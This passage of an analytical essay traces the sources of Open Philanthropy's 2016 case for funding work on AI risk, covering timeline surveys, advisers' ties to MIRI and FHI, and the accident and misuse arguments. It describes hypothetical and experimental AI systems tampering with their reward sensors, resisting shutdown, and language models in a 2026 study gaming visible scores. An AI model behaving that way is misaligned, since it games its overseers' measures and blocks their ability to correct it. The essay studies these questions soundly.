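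| Group | Asked in | Replies | Median year for a 10% chance | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 6% |
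| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | May 2013 | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 8% |

Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31%) replied, and 115 of those had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted. The invitation also mentioned that Bostrom would use the answers in his book. These ties may have affected the answers about danger, since the conference groups thought a catastrophe at least twice as likely as the other two groups did. They seem to have mattered little for the dates, since all four groups' median years for a 10% chance fall between 2020 and 2024.

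Karnofsky used only the answers of the most-cited authors. Their mean year for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2034, just within his 20-year window, and their median was 2024. He also considered high-level machine intelligence a more demanding standard than transformative AI, so transformative AI could come sooner. But only 29 people had answered, and he suspected that many of them had given the first number that came to mind. Their dates could be too early if experts who bother to answer are unusually enthusiastic about AI, or too late if they overlooked how fast money and researchers were entering the field.

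Some prominent researchers publicly disagreed with the survey. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky thought Ng might be right about some forms of AI but could find no systematic argument for the view.

### Muehlhauser's reviews and the computing power of the brain

Luke Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI in 2015, reviewed the evidence on timelines for Open Philanthropy. He identified the most-cited authors as the best group to consult. In the other surveys, he wrote, most participants were not AI scientists, were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or had not been chosen by an objective standard. He did not search the literature because he had followed this small field since 2011. He relied heavily on AI Impacts, a forecasting project where Katja Grace and Paul Christiano published, and also used a MIRI dataset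 of past predictions.

Much of this material came from people connected with MIRI, but Muehlhauser concluded that people knew "very little" about when such AI would come. His own 70% confidence interval ran from 10 to 120 years, and he called even that unstable. He suspected that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems implausible and anything later seems overconfident. The median date in the collected predictions seemed to have moved later by about one year every year.

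Muehlhauser also reviewed forecasts of when computers would match the brain. Forecasters estimate how much computation a brain performs, then extend the trend in computing prices to find when that much will be affordable. A method associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec implied that brain-equivalent computing already cost about $3 an hour. Other assumptions gave dates from 2019 to 2087. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, and most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to expected software to be the harder problem. He was inclined to place "very little weight" on this type of forecast, and Karnofsky agreed.

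These forecasts roughly matched the surveys, but Muehlhauser warned against counting the two as independent evidence. Moravec's and Ray Kurzweil's calculations had been well known for years and might have influenced many of the experts' answers.

A second review, Muehlhauser's *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, examined the complaint that AI researchers have always promised too much. It found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. I. J. Good, for example, guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978. But in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. The collected forecasts were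 also less varied than they looked, because about 70% came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

Karnofsky concluded from this that researchers' enthusiasm should be discounted somewhat, but not extremely. He admitted that he and his colleagues might well have believed the early forecasts if they had been around at the time.

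### Deep learning and the core open problems

The rest of Karnofsky's case was about whether AI would need a separate insight for each kind of mental work. Many people he spoke to assumed it would, so that a program for reading scientific papers would have little in common with one for designing experiments. Others thought a few general methods might be enough for nearly every kind. He considered both views compatible with what was known about AI and the brain, but thought recent results had made the second more plausible.

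Daniel Dewey listed those results for him. In the best-known image recognition contest, the best program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. On a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, transcription errors fell from about 24% to about 8% between 2011 and 2015. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. All of these systems used deep learning. Dewey had come from FHI, but the results were public, and he chose them based on what the technical advisers thought had impressed or surprised academic researchers.

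Karnofsky saw a "live possibility" that deep learning, with perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough for transformative AI. He relied on Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt to judge how likely this was. They spent several months writing a document on the "core open problems" of AI, meaning kinds of reasoning that seem important and that people can do, but that researchers had not reproduced. They also discussed research that might solve these problems. Open Philanthropy then invited them to a meeting at its offices with three other early-career researchers from leading universities and companies, and all six later revised the document together.

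Karnofsky concluded from these discussions that the list of problems was not clearly very long, though the group might have missed many. He thought some of the problems might share a solution, and that better deep learning might solve many of them. None clearly required decades of trial and error or further study of the brain. Some could still prove very hard, such as unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabeled data. Taken together, the group's personal estimates pointed to a chance of 10% or more within 20 years.

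Karnofsky's own estimate was the same, and he said which evidence could have changed it. He could have given a much lower probability if the list of problems had been longer and more varied, or if the advisers' estimates had been lower. The surveys and computing trends were secondary evidence. He could have become more doubtful if they had pointed to much later dates, but he did not think they could justify his view by themselves.

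### Reliance on friends

Karnofsky thus relied least on the parts of the estimate most closely linked to MIRI and FHI. He could have reached much the same number from the advisers' discussions even if Müller, Bostrom and Muehlhauser had never written about timelines, but by his own account he could not have defended it without the advisers. Neither MIRI nor FHI was known for building machine learning systems, while Karnofsky considered all three advisers to be at the cutting edge of that work. In this respect, his timeline came less from the two institutes than his views about the dangers did.

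Karnofsky described the advisers as close friends whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, and said that they were fairly junior and did not represent the field. People who join that movement and then volunteer for months of speculation about the future of AI probably take the possibility of powerful AI more seriously than most of their colleagues do. Karnofsky also noted that the exercise was unlikely to help anyone's career, which would have put off researchers who thought the question pointless. The six people involved had also worked on one document for months, so their opinions were no longer independent.

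He and his colleagues also looked for objections by discussing their conclusions with a significant number of other AI researchers, and saw few signs that their view was "clearly unreasonable". A researcher could easily find 10% too high without finding it absurd, so this is weak support for the estimate, especially as the conversations were confidential and often short.

The best argument for trusting the group is that it went into much more detail than any survey. A researcher who has to name the remaining obstacles and say how people might overcome them is doing something closer to analysis than one who only gives a year. However, readers in 2016 could not check the analysis because the document was not public. Karnofsky did not expect to convince them. He wrote that even with the document, they would have trouble judging whether the group had picked the right problems. He could think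 of no way for outsiders to reach his view except by becoming experts themselves or forming "their own high-trust relationships with technical advisors".

### The estimate in late 2026

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI has not yet been met, though AI has come much closer to it than most people expected in 2016.

AI that can replace human scientists would meet Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI. The best measurements of how far AI can do research come from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much coding agents speed up AI research and where they remain unreliable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference,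 the running of finished models. OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

By mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of their own, according to Fortune (2026). The company said it now had an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It hopes to have, by March 2028, a system that can set its own research questions. The intern falls short of Karnofsky's standard, which was a system that could do all of a scientist's work unaided.

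AI could also qualify as transformative by taking over most of the paid work people did in 2016, much of which was physical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots well enough in 2027 to fold laundry at about human speed, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Finally, no surveillance system or autonomous weapon has yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

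About nine and a half of Karnofsky's 20 years remain, and people who follow AI closely now give probabilities well above his 10% minimum. Erdil, the more cautious speaker in that debate, gives a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other speaker, puts it above 50%. Christiano told the same interviewer that, if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Karnofsky was slow to raise his own estimate. In 2021, on his blog Cold Takes, he still put the chance at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

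Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argued that Open Philanthropy's timelines had been much too long. He compared its experts to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of it sinking within the next week. Karnofsky replied on LessWrong that he now put the chance above 50% by 2036, "indeed by 2031 or so". But he thought a chance of 10% to 50% had been plenty to justify urgent action, and said he had spent a lot of time between 2016 and 2022 on what Open Philanthropy should do if only three, five or ten years remained.

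Some FHI staff expected AI sooner than Karnofsky's minimum might suggest. In the same discussion, the philosopher Toby Ord described an exercise he ran in 2017 with eight well-known FHI staff, not including Bostrom. Their median dates for artificial general intelligence ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the median of those dates was 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled that close advisers to people at Open Philanthropy had timelines of 10 to 20 years at about that time. If so, "at least 10%" was much more cautious than the views of some of the funder's advisers.

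Forecasts are later under stricter definitions. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy adapted Karnofsky's definition to mean software that could speed up world economic growth tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. Matthew Barnett, who pointed out this definition to Yudkowsky, expected that to happen around 2045. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews doubts that growth will reach 30%. He criticized effective altruism's interest in AI as a journalist in 2015, but now works for the funder and says he was plainly wrong to dismiss the subject.

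### What one outcome can show

Suppose three people in 2016 put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 1%, 10% and 50%. Its arrival by then would be ten times as probable under the 10% estimate as under the 1% estimate, and five times as probable under the 50% estimate as under the 10% estimate. Arrival would therefore count against the 1% estimate without showing that 10% was right. If it does not arrive by then, that outcome was only 1.1 times as probable under the 1% estimate as under the 10% estimate (0.99 against 0.90). Someone who began evenly divided between those two estimates would still give the 10% estimate a 48% chance of being the better one.

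Karnofsky's claim is even harder to score because he said "at least" 10%, which is also compatible with the 50% estimate. His two levels of confidence were about what a better investigation would find, so they cannot be checked against the date transformative AI arrives.

A long record of similar forecasts would be more informative, since about a tenth of the events that a good forecaster puts at 10% should happen. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who made 20 independent forecasts at 10% would have about a 12% chance of seeing none come true. Such records hardly exist for forecasts of ten years or more. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for them and found that many old forecasts were too vague to judge.

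The reasons Karnofsky gave are easier to check than the number. He thought that a few general methods might let AI do many kinds of mental work, and that deep learning might be one of them. Progress over the past decade has fit that view, and Matthews notes that even most computer scientists did not expect deep learning to succeed so fast. This is good evidence that the advisers understood their field, but understanding how AI will progress does not guarantee accurate predictions of when. MacAskill remembers a couple of leading safety researchers arguing in 2017 for timelines of five years. They were right about how much could be gained by scaling up existing methods, but their predicted date of 2022 was too early.

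## The accident premise and the rest of the 2016 case

A one-in-ten chance of transformative AI by 2036 would justify a program on its risks only if such AI could do enormous harm. Karnofsky also had to show that few people were trying to prevent that harm and that more money could help. He expected the harm to come mainly from accidents or misuse, and his arguments about these two risks have quite different origins.

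### From a badly chosen goal to a catastrophe

The accident argument of May 2016 begins with systems that pursue goals, such as those that engineers train by reinforcement learning. Karnofsky expected these systems to pursue their goals more effectively as they improved, and in ways that people would find harder to predict and understand. He then reasoned as follows:

1. Programmers will sometimes specify a goal that differs from the one they meant, or a system will fail to notice that its circumstances have changed.
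2. People may not catch the resulting behavior. A harmful plan can look like a clever one, and it may appear only in complicated real situations that nobody reproduced in testing.
3. Institutions that are racing to deploy powerful systems may skip precautions that take time.
4. A highly intelligent system could then pursue the wrong goal unchecked, with powerful technologies at its disposal.

His example was a system that tampers with its own reward. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, had built a program that learned to play Atari video games by treating the score as its reward. A future system with access to the outside world could alter the sensor that reports its reward to always show the maximum, then stop people from repairing the sensor or switching the system off. This would formally solve the problem its designers had set. A less capable version would never find this solution,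 so the system could seem safe in tests and still be dangerous in use.

Most of the danger comes from instrumental convergence, because staying switched on lets the system collect more reward. Suppose it collects one unit of reward a day from the altered sensor, and each day there is a 1% chance that somebody switches it off. It can expect to collect about 1/0.01 = 100 units. If it cuts the daily chance to 0.1%, it can expect about 1,000. So a system that plans to maximize its total reward has a strong reason to stop people from switching it off. But training with rewards might not produce such a planner, because the system may only learn habits that earned rewards in training.

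Nine months earlier, Open Philanthropy's staff had seen reward tampering as a possible reason not to worry. In their August 2015 cause report, they wrote that an AI with a bad goal might set its own reward to the maximum instead of doing anything catastrophic. In a note, they quoted Bostrom's opposite view, that such a system could go on to convert much of the universe into infrastructure that serves its goal. Karnofsky's example is closer to Bostrom's view, and he did not return to the earlier doubt.

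He did not consider the overall likelihood of such an accident high, but he had found very large differences of opinion about it and could imagine changing his mind within a year. He wrote that many people in the field were concerned and that he had seen no clear argument that accidents would be easy to prevent. As with the reception of *Superintelligence*, part of his confidence came from the absence of good objections.

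### The notes to the 2015 report

Karnofsky only outlined accident risk in the announcement. The staff had made a fuller case in the cause report, where they noted where many of their points came from. They gave seven reasons for taking the risk of losing control of advanced AI seriously.

In notes 14 and 15 they credited two of these arguments to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, the first people they knew of to have made them. One argument compares people with other animals. The fate of many species now depends on human decisions, probably because humans are more intelligent, and humans often harm animals by competing with them for resources rather than out of malice. People might come to depend in the same way on machines more intelligent than they are. The other argument is that the machines might not need to be much more intelligent. Evolution had relatively little time to turn our hominid ancestors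 into humans, so the gain in intelligence may have been small in absolute terms, but it had an enormous effect on the planet.

The staff admitted in the same notes that they had not documented the factual claims behind these arguments, and they referred readers to a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky. This is the clearest case of the funder adopting content from MIRI and FHI with little visible checking. But both arguments are about how powerful an intelligent machine might be, and neither is a reason to expect that its goals will be wrong.

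Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning at Stanford University, gave two more reasons. He thought AI systems might change too quickly for engineers to make them safe by trial and error. Unlike a bridge, which has to do only a few well-understood things, an advanced AI system would act in a wide range of situations. He also warned about opaque automated systems, which had already contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

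Steinhardt also told the staff that he expected machine learning to give systems knowledge much more easily than suitable goals, because a system that has learned a false fact can discover the mistake when its predictions fail, but it may never get any sign that it has learned the wrong values. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only that high intelligence and bad goals can go together, whereas Steinhardt gave a technical reason to think they might in practice. He knew MIRI's views, since he and Amodei had joined Karnofsky at a 2013 meeting about MIRI's strategy, but a reader can assess his argument without trusting MIRI.

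The staff relied heavily on *Superintelligence* for two of the remaining reasons: a machine could use abilities such as strategic planning and social influence to gain power, and nobody had a clear way to build a powerful agent that avoided these problems. The seventh reason was the open letter that many researchers signed after the Puerto Rico conference. The staff saw reason for concern under two readings of the letter: either the signatories meant to support research on loss of control, or well-qualified people were failing to examine the question. But the letter cannot be evidence of a real danger under both readings. The second is at most a reason to study the question more. The letter was also not fully separate from MIRI, because the accompanying research document named MIRI among the groups whose work others could extend or criticize.

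### Russell and the paperclip argument

The staff also wrote that Stuart Russell had expressed concerns similar to Bostrom's. They cited an interview from before *Superintelligence* came out, which they had summarized in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). Russell discussed two ways of giving a machine acceptable goals. Designers could write a utility function, but it was unclear how to write one that would never lead to unacceptable decisions. Or they could train the machine with rewards, but then they would have to define exactly when it gets one. According to the summary, Bostrom's "paperclip argument" applies to both approaches.

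So Russell already knew Bostrom's argument, and we should not count them as having discovered it independently. Russell had other connections to the same circle. He sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which Jaan Tallinn had co-founded, and he suggested that GiveWell talk to four people, including Bostrom. Steinhardt took part in the interview.

But Russell was well qualified to judge for himself whether training with rewards avoids the difficulty of writing down a goal, and he thought it might not. In the Edge.org discussion of *Superintelligence*, he explained that a system optimizing an objective that depends on only some of the variables it controls will often set the others to extreme values, even when people care about them. For example, a factory might have $100 to spend, make one item per dollar, and need $2 to run a filter that keeps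 its waste out of a river. A program that maximizes the number of items will turn the filter off, however much pollution results, because the factory can then make 100 items instead of 98.

A reader can check this reasoning without relying on Bostrom's authority, and it applies to quite simple programs. Some of Russell's other points came from his own experience. A workshop he ran in the late 1990s, called "The Big Picture", left him with the impression that most AI researchers were not interested in the long-term effects of major advances. He also expected a race to improve and deploy powerful AI, as there had been with nuclear weapons.

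Open Philanthropy's money cannot explain Russell's views, because the Future of Life Institute grants program it helped fund opened about a year after the interview. *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar 2016) reports that the institute later recommended $342,727 for his research on value alignment. Russell's agreement is therefore stronger evidence than that of someone who merely trusted Bostrom, but weaker than an independent discovery would have been.

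Russell found little serious discussion of the risks among his colleagues. But two months later another senior researcher, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, described the AI community as concerned about the risks that advanced AI posed to society, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014).

### Misuse

The funder's advisers contributed most to the argument about misuse. In the cause report, the staff wrote that governments could use machine learning to analyze vast amounts of surveillance data. If a country expected a rival to automate its military strategy, that could upset nuclear deterrence. Dario Amodei suggested to them that this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. Steinhardt worried about cyberattacks. He thought a small group could hijack cars and other internet-connected devices, and get the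 computing power it needed from other people's machines. The largest network of hijacked computers had already reached 30 million machines.

The staff understood that misuse had not been a major focus for MIRI or FHI, again citing a conversation with Amodei. Russell had also raised a form of misuse in 2014, when he pointed out that militaries could easily modify drones to find and kill people without a human operator's approval.

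The case for misuse risk needs fewer assumptions than the case for accidents. A dictator or terrorist supplies the bad goal, so misuse risk would remain even if MIRI and FHI were wrong that goals are hard to specify correctly and that machines would resist interference. It might even grow, because a machine that does exactly what its user wants is more useful to a dictator than one that often goes wrong.

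But Karnofsky had less to support this argument. He called the possible damage nearly limitless but gave no probability and worked out no scenario in detail. He was also wary of paying people to discuss misuse, since they would have a reason to attract as much attention as possible and might encourage governments to regulate too early. A year later, the program's head, Dewey (2017), described the subject a little differently in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. He distinguished misalignment risks (whether AI systems will reliably do what people want) from strategic risks (how powerful people and institutions will react to advanced AI).

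### Neglectedness

To support the claim that AI risk was neglected, Karnofsky could cite figures that outsiders could largely check. MIRI raised $1,237,557 in 2014, and FHI's annual budget was about £700,000 in 2013. Elon Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for a three-year program, and about 300 teams applied, asking for about $100 million in total. The applications suggest that another funder could have found work to support, although researchers may apply for a grant without thinking the risk is urgent.

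When Karnofsky judged how neglected the subject was, he counted only work dedicated to the risks of advanced AI, and most of the organizations doing it had ties to effective altruism. But machine learning researchers had already written a good deal about making systems robust and letting them explore safely, and the cause looks less neglected if that work is included. Karnofsky also worried that the large AI laboratories might end up doing everything he hoped to fund.

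### Tractability and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Karnofsky used to think that technical work on AI risk would be useless, because people would be building AI in completely different ways by the time transformative AI arrived. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and conversations about open technical problems had convinced him that there was plenty worth doing regardless of when it arrived. The same few technical advisers heavily influenced his thinking on both points, so a mistake in their judgment could undermine both.

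For the 2015 report, Amodei and Steinhardt had suggested five areas of research: getting systems to learn people's values instead of relying on hand-written goals, making them better at recognizing when their predictions are unreliable, making their conclusions easier to understand, making their performance hold up better when circumstances change, and improving their user interfaces.

In June 2016, about a month after the announcement, all four technical advisers published a more detailed list with John Schulman of OpenAI and Dan Mané of Google. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

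- *Side effects.* The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- *Reward hacking.* The robot gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- *Scalable oversight.* People can check only a few of the robot's decisions, and from those it has to learn that it may throw away a candy wrapper but not a stray cellphone.
- *Safe exploration.* The robot should try out different ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
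- *Distributional shift.* Strategies that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Side effects and reward hacking both arise from the gap between what designers intend and what they specify. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares of MIRI had illustrated that gap by imagining a superintelligent system with the task of curing cancer. Amodei and colleagues thought that such extreme scenarios tended to encourage imprecise speculation, and that people could discuss accidents productively without them. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah's announcement of their paper, called most earlier discussion of AI safety "very hypothetical and speculative".

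Some of the evidence had nothing to do with MIRI or FHI. Researchers had used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would keep time, and the algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Game-playing programs had won by exploiting glitches. Economists had long known the general problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

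But the paper also drew on the older discussion. Amodei and colleagues credited MIRI with studying several of the same issues more philosophically, including wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward. They noted that Stuart Armstrong of FHI had already discussed a version of the side-effects problem. They also cited a 2011 paper on wireheading by Daniel Dewey, who was running Open Philanthropy's AI program by the time their own paper came out. They thanked Karnofsky, Dewey and Beckstead for discussions. Christiano, like Russell, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute's program. Machine learning researchers had done much more work on safe exploration and distributional shift than on faulty objectives, the problem that matters most to the accident argument.

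*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes many experiments, so it is good evidence that researchers could do useful ones, but it is weaker evidence that accidents could be catastrophic. Amodei and colleagues called small accidents a very concrete threat but found the risk of larger ones harder to gauge. People who list problems in their own field may also be too optimistic about solving them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems to real cases and looked for aspects that existing frameworks did not adequately address.

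### What the funder left out or softened

By Karnofsky's definition, AI could be transformative without surpassing people at nearly everything. This made it easier to defend a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and the definition suits the argument about misuse. It supports the accident argument less well, because he thought a catastrophic accident was plausible only with certain kinds of AI. The danger he described comes from a highly intelligent, autonomous system.

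His 10% therefore covers all transformative AI, including kinds that could not cause such an accident. If, for illustration, there is a 50% chance that transformative AI would involve a system that could, and a 5% chance that such a system would cause a catastrophe, the overall probability is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400. A funder that accepts a high chance of failure might still think this risk worth a great deal of effort to reduce. But if any one of the three numbers is ten times too high, the result falls to 1 in 4,000.

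The 2016 case also no longer required a very fast transition to superhuman AI. In 2015 the staff had quoted Bostrom's view that AI would more likely pass from human-level to superhuman ability at a fast or medium pace than slowly, but they found this highly uncertain. They pointed out that chess programs took decades to go from competing with the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote only that rapid, unexpected progress could make the risks worse. Slower progress would leave more time to repair faults, but in Karnofsky's account testing might not reveal them and competitors might not stop to look. The argument thus came to depend less on predicting how machines will improve themselves and more on claims about engineering and competition, which researchers can study now.

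He softened other parts of the older case too. He had once objected that AI might be a tool, and he now limited the accident argument to systems that pursue goals. He kept only one point from Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, that a system might avoid being shut down. He argued for the importance of AI by comparing it with the funder's work on U.S. policy, without appealing to the number of people who might live in the distant future.

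Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at FHI, later thought that the original arguments had received too little scrutiny for the money and careers they had influenced, according to the institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He still supported expanding the field.

### Recent experiments on reward hacking

In 2016 Karnofsky thought the risks did not apply to the AI systems of the day. Researchers can now test parts of the accident argument on language models. Most known cases of reward hacking by these models were discovered only after companies had built them, and outsiders cannot retrain the models to find the cause. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) therefore reports three kinds of experiment in a setting the researchers could control. Ömer Veysel Çağatan is at Koç University in Istanbul, and Xuandong Zhao is at the University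 of California, Berkeley. They did the work as part of SPAR, an AI safety research program, and their paper lists no funder.

The researchers converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple grid puzzles from 2017, to text. In five of the puzzles, the system's visible score can differ from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. Four language models, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba, each played 100 rounds of up to 50 moves.

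In one puzzle, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile, and the visible score penalizes the shortcut only when a supervisor is present. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28 on the visible score and 13 on the hidden one. In another puzzle, which resembles Karnofsky's example, the system is supposed to water tomatoes but can tamper with its own observations so that they all look watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.3 on the visible score and 3.4 on the hidden one, while one of Alibaba's models scored 5.0 on both.

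These results are less alarming than they look, because Çağatan and Zhao deliberately told the models nothing about the goals or rules, so the models may have broken rules they didn't know about. They checked this with a boat race in which the system earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction but is supposed to complete laps. When they told Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. A related model that reasons at greater length scored 48 without that instruction. Missing instructions therefore explained much of the first model's failure, but probably not all of it.

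In the third experiment, Çağatan and Zhao used reinforcement learning to train four smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the visible score alone. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible and hidden scores, with no such gap between them. After training on the boat race, the two largest models had visible scores of about 22 and hidden scores near 0. Completing laps would have earned a hidden score of about 50, but the models had learned to move back and forth over a single arrow. On some of the puzzles, the researchers also tried more detailed feedback, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and a bonus for varied behavior. None of these removed the problem. Because of cost, they stopped the largest model's training on the boat race and the supervisor puzzle before it had fully settled.

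This is direct evidence for one step of the accident argument, that training on a faulty measure can produce a system that does well on the measure and badly at the real task. The result does not depend on anyone's reputation, even though the puzzles grew partly out of earlier safety research. One of the puzzles' designers, Laurent Orseau, had worked with FHI's Armstrong on systems that people can safely interrupt.

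However, the models failed somewhat differently from how Karnofsky feared. His imagined system tampers with its reward because it is so capable, whereas the trained models took the first easy reward they found and never discovered anything better. In the boat race, the model that reasoned the most did what the designers wanted. Training also greatly improved performance on a puzzle whose layout changes, so at least some failures to cope with new circumstances seem fixable.

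One result does support his worry about testing. In a puzzle about switching the system off, the model that reasoned at length got the highest hidden score, apparently because it did not resist interruption. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the off switch for an object to collect. Someone who saw only the score would have thought the model was safer than it was. These small puzzles cannot show whether a much more capable system would resist people or cause a catastrophe.

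### The premises and their sources

The table uses the earlier distinction between adopting an argument's content, trusting someone's judgment, and having one's attention drawn to a subject. The sources are the earliest traceable from the funder's public record and the related papers, so some of the ideas may be older.

| Premise | Earliest traceable source | Kind of reliance | Does the case survive without it? |
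|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI has at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 | The technical advisers' discussions in 2015 and 2016 | Judgment | Yes, but as a lower priority |
| Greater intelligence could give machines great power over people | Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Content | Partly: misuse of narrower AI remains |
| Specified goals may differ from intended ones | MIRI for powerful AI; Goodhart's law for the general problem | Content, with further arguments from Steinhardt and Russell | Partly: misuse remains |
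| A system may resist people who try to stop it | Omohundro and Bostrom | Content | Yes, but people could correct more accidents |
| Testing may miss dangerous behavior | Steinhardt, in the 2015 notes | Content and judgment | Yes, but accident risk is much lower |
| Racing developers may neglect precautions | People who spoke to Karnofsky by 2012; Russell in 2014 | Content | Yes, but accident risk is lower |
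| People may misuse advanced AI | Russell on weapons in 2014; Amodei and Steinhardt in 2015 | Content and judgment | Yes, if accident risk is large enough |
| Few others fund this work | The funder's own survey of organizations and budgets | Mostly its own research | Only weakly: its money would add less |
| Useful work is possible now | Amodei and Steinhardt in 2015, later Amodei and colleagues | Judgment | Only as a bet on building up a field |
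| AI will surpass people at nearly everything | Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Attention | Yes: Karnofsky did not require it |
| The transition will be very fast | Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Attention | Yes: Karnofsky thought speed would add to the risk |
| The size of the distant future makes prevention overwhelmingly important | Bostrom in 2003 | Attention | Yes: the announcement makes its case without it |

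## How the funder checked the arguments and who did the checking

Karnofsky and his staff took much of the accident argument from MIRI and FHI, and they tried to test it in three main ways. In 2014 and 2015 they looked for good arguments against preparing for AI risk. In early 2016 they discussed their plans with AI researchers they did not know well. That year they also commissioned a review of MIRI's research. Many of the people who ran these checks had themselves come to the subject through MIRI, FHI or effective altruism.

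### Staff and advisers

The table lists the people who did most to bring the arguments to the funder or to test them.

| Person | Earlier connection | Part in the funder's work |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Dewey | Worked at FHI and the Future of Life Institute; research associate at MIRI | Ran the AI program and studied MIRI's research agenda |
| Nick Beckstead | Worked at FHI; shared a house with Karnofsky | Led the investigation of the MIRI grant |
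| Luke Muehlhauser | Directed MIRI until 2015 | Reviewed the evidence on timelines |
| Carl Shulman | Belonged to the circle that introduced Karnofsky to MIRI's views | Helped persuade Karnofsky that people in effective altruism reasoned carefully |
| Paul Christiano | Attended a MIRI workshop in 2012 and later wrote a paper with its staff | Reviewed MIRI's research |
| Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt | Friends of Karnofsky through GiveWell and effective altruism | Estimated timelines and reviewed MIRI's research |

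Karnofsky saw these connections as an advantage. He thought it would be easy to do harm in this field, for instance by provoking exaggerated news stories or annoying AI researchers, and that a funder could best avoid this by knowing the people who had thought hardest about the subject. Not everyone in the table favored MIRI; Amodei had doubted the relevance of its ideas in 2011.

### Friends and the echo chamber

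In the May 2016 announcement, Karnofsky said one of his reservations was that he might be working in an "echo chamber", with his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing his belief in the importance of AI risk too strongly.

A month earlier, in the post on hits-based giving, he had explained why he was willing to accept such a risk. If he barred his friends from advising him or applying for grants, he would lose some of the opinions he valued most, and perhaps one of the few projects that would account for much of the funder's impact. Instead, he proposed that staff disclose relevant relationships to decision-makers, look for the best counterarguments, try to understand the main issues themselves, ask how their friendships might be affecting their judgment, and consult colleagues without such ties.

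This is a good argument for listening to friends' ideas, but a weaker one for relying on friends to check them. A funder that expects most of its grants to fail can accept some bad ideas, but it still needs a reasonable estimate of how likely each idea is to succeed. If the same friends supply both the idea and the estimate, a mistake they share will affect both.

The last safeguard was also hard to apply to AI. Open Philanthropy said its page on the MIRI grant mainly expressed the opinions of Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky, two of whom had worked at FHI. In August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about its staff's personal relationships with partner organizations, so outsiders had less information about such ties.

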